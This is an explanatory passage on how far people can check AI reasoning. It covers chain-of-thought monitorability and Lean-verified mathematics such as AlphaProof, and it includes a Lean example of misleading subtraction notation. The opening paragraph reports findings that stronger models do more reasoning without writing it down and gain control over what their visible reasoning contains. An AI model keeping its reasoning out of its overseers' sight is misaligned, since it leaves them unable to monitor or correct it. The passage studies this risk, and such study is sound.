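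Written reasoning may also become less complete as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported in September that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model was doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

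### Mathematics checked in Lean

In mathematics, a model can write its whole argument in a formal language such as Lean, so the proof itself needs no translation. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if every inference follows the rules of the logic.

AlphaProof, the theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, writes its proofs in Lean. Such a proof provides much stronger assurance than a pass from VeriCoT. The proof starts from axioms and precise definitions, so no language model has to judge whether a premise is common sense. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is proved, however the model arrived at it. Such proofs are harder to produce outside mathematics. Cui and colleagues chose Prolog partly because proof assistants such as Lean need specialised libraries of definitions. Mathematicians have built a large library for Lean, but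 a question about benefits needs new definitions of terms such as "qualifies".

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. A mistake in a formal definition can turn a theorem into a claim about something else, and the kernel cannot detect the error.

Even simple notation can mislead. The following line claims that two different whole numbers can have a difference of zero, and Lean accepts it:

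```
example : ∃ a b : Nat, a - b = 0 ∧ a ≠ b := ⟨5, 7, by decide⟩
```

The proof uses 5 and 7, and it works because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 5 − 7 is defined as 0. The reasoning is valid, but someone who read the minus sign in the usual way would misunderstand what it proves. Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a long proof, since an expert needs to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on.

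A Lean proof also does not show which concepts the model used to find it. The proof contains the definitions used in the argument, but the model may have chosen its steps by recognising patterns that correspond to none of them. AlphaProof, for example, cannot explain its choice of steps. Not knowing these concepts does not weaken the theorem, but it matters for predicting which other problems the model can solve and for judging how far to trust its advice on questions that nobody has formalised.
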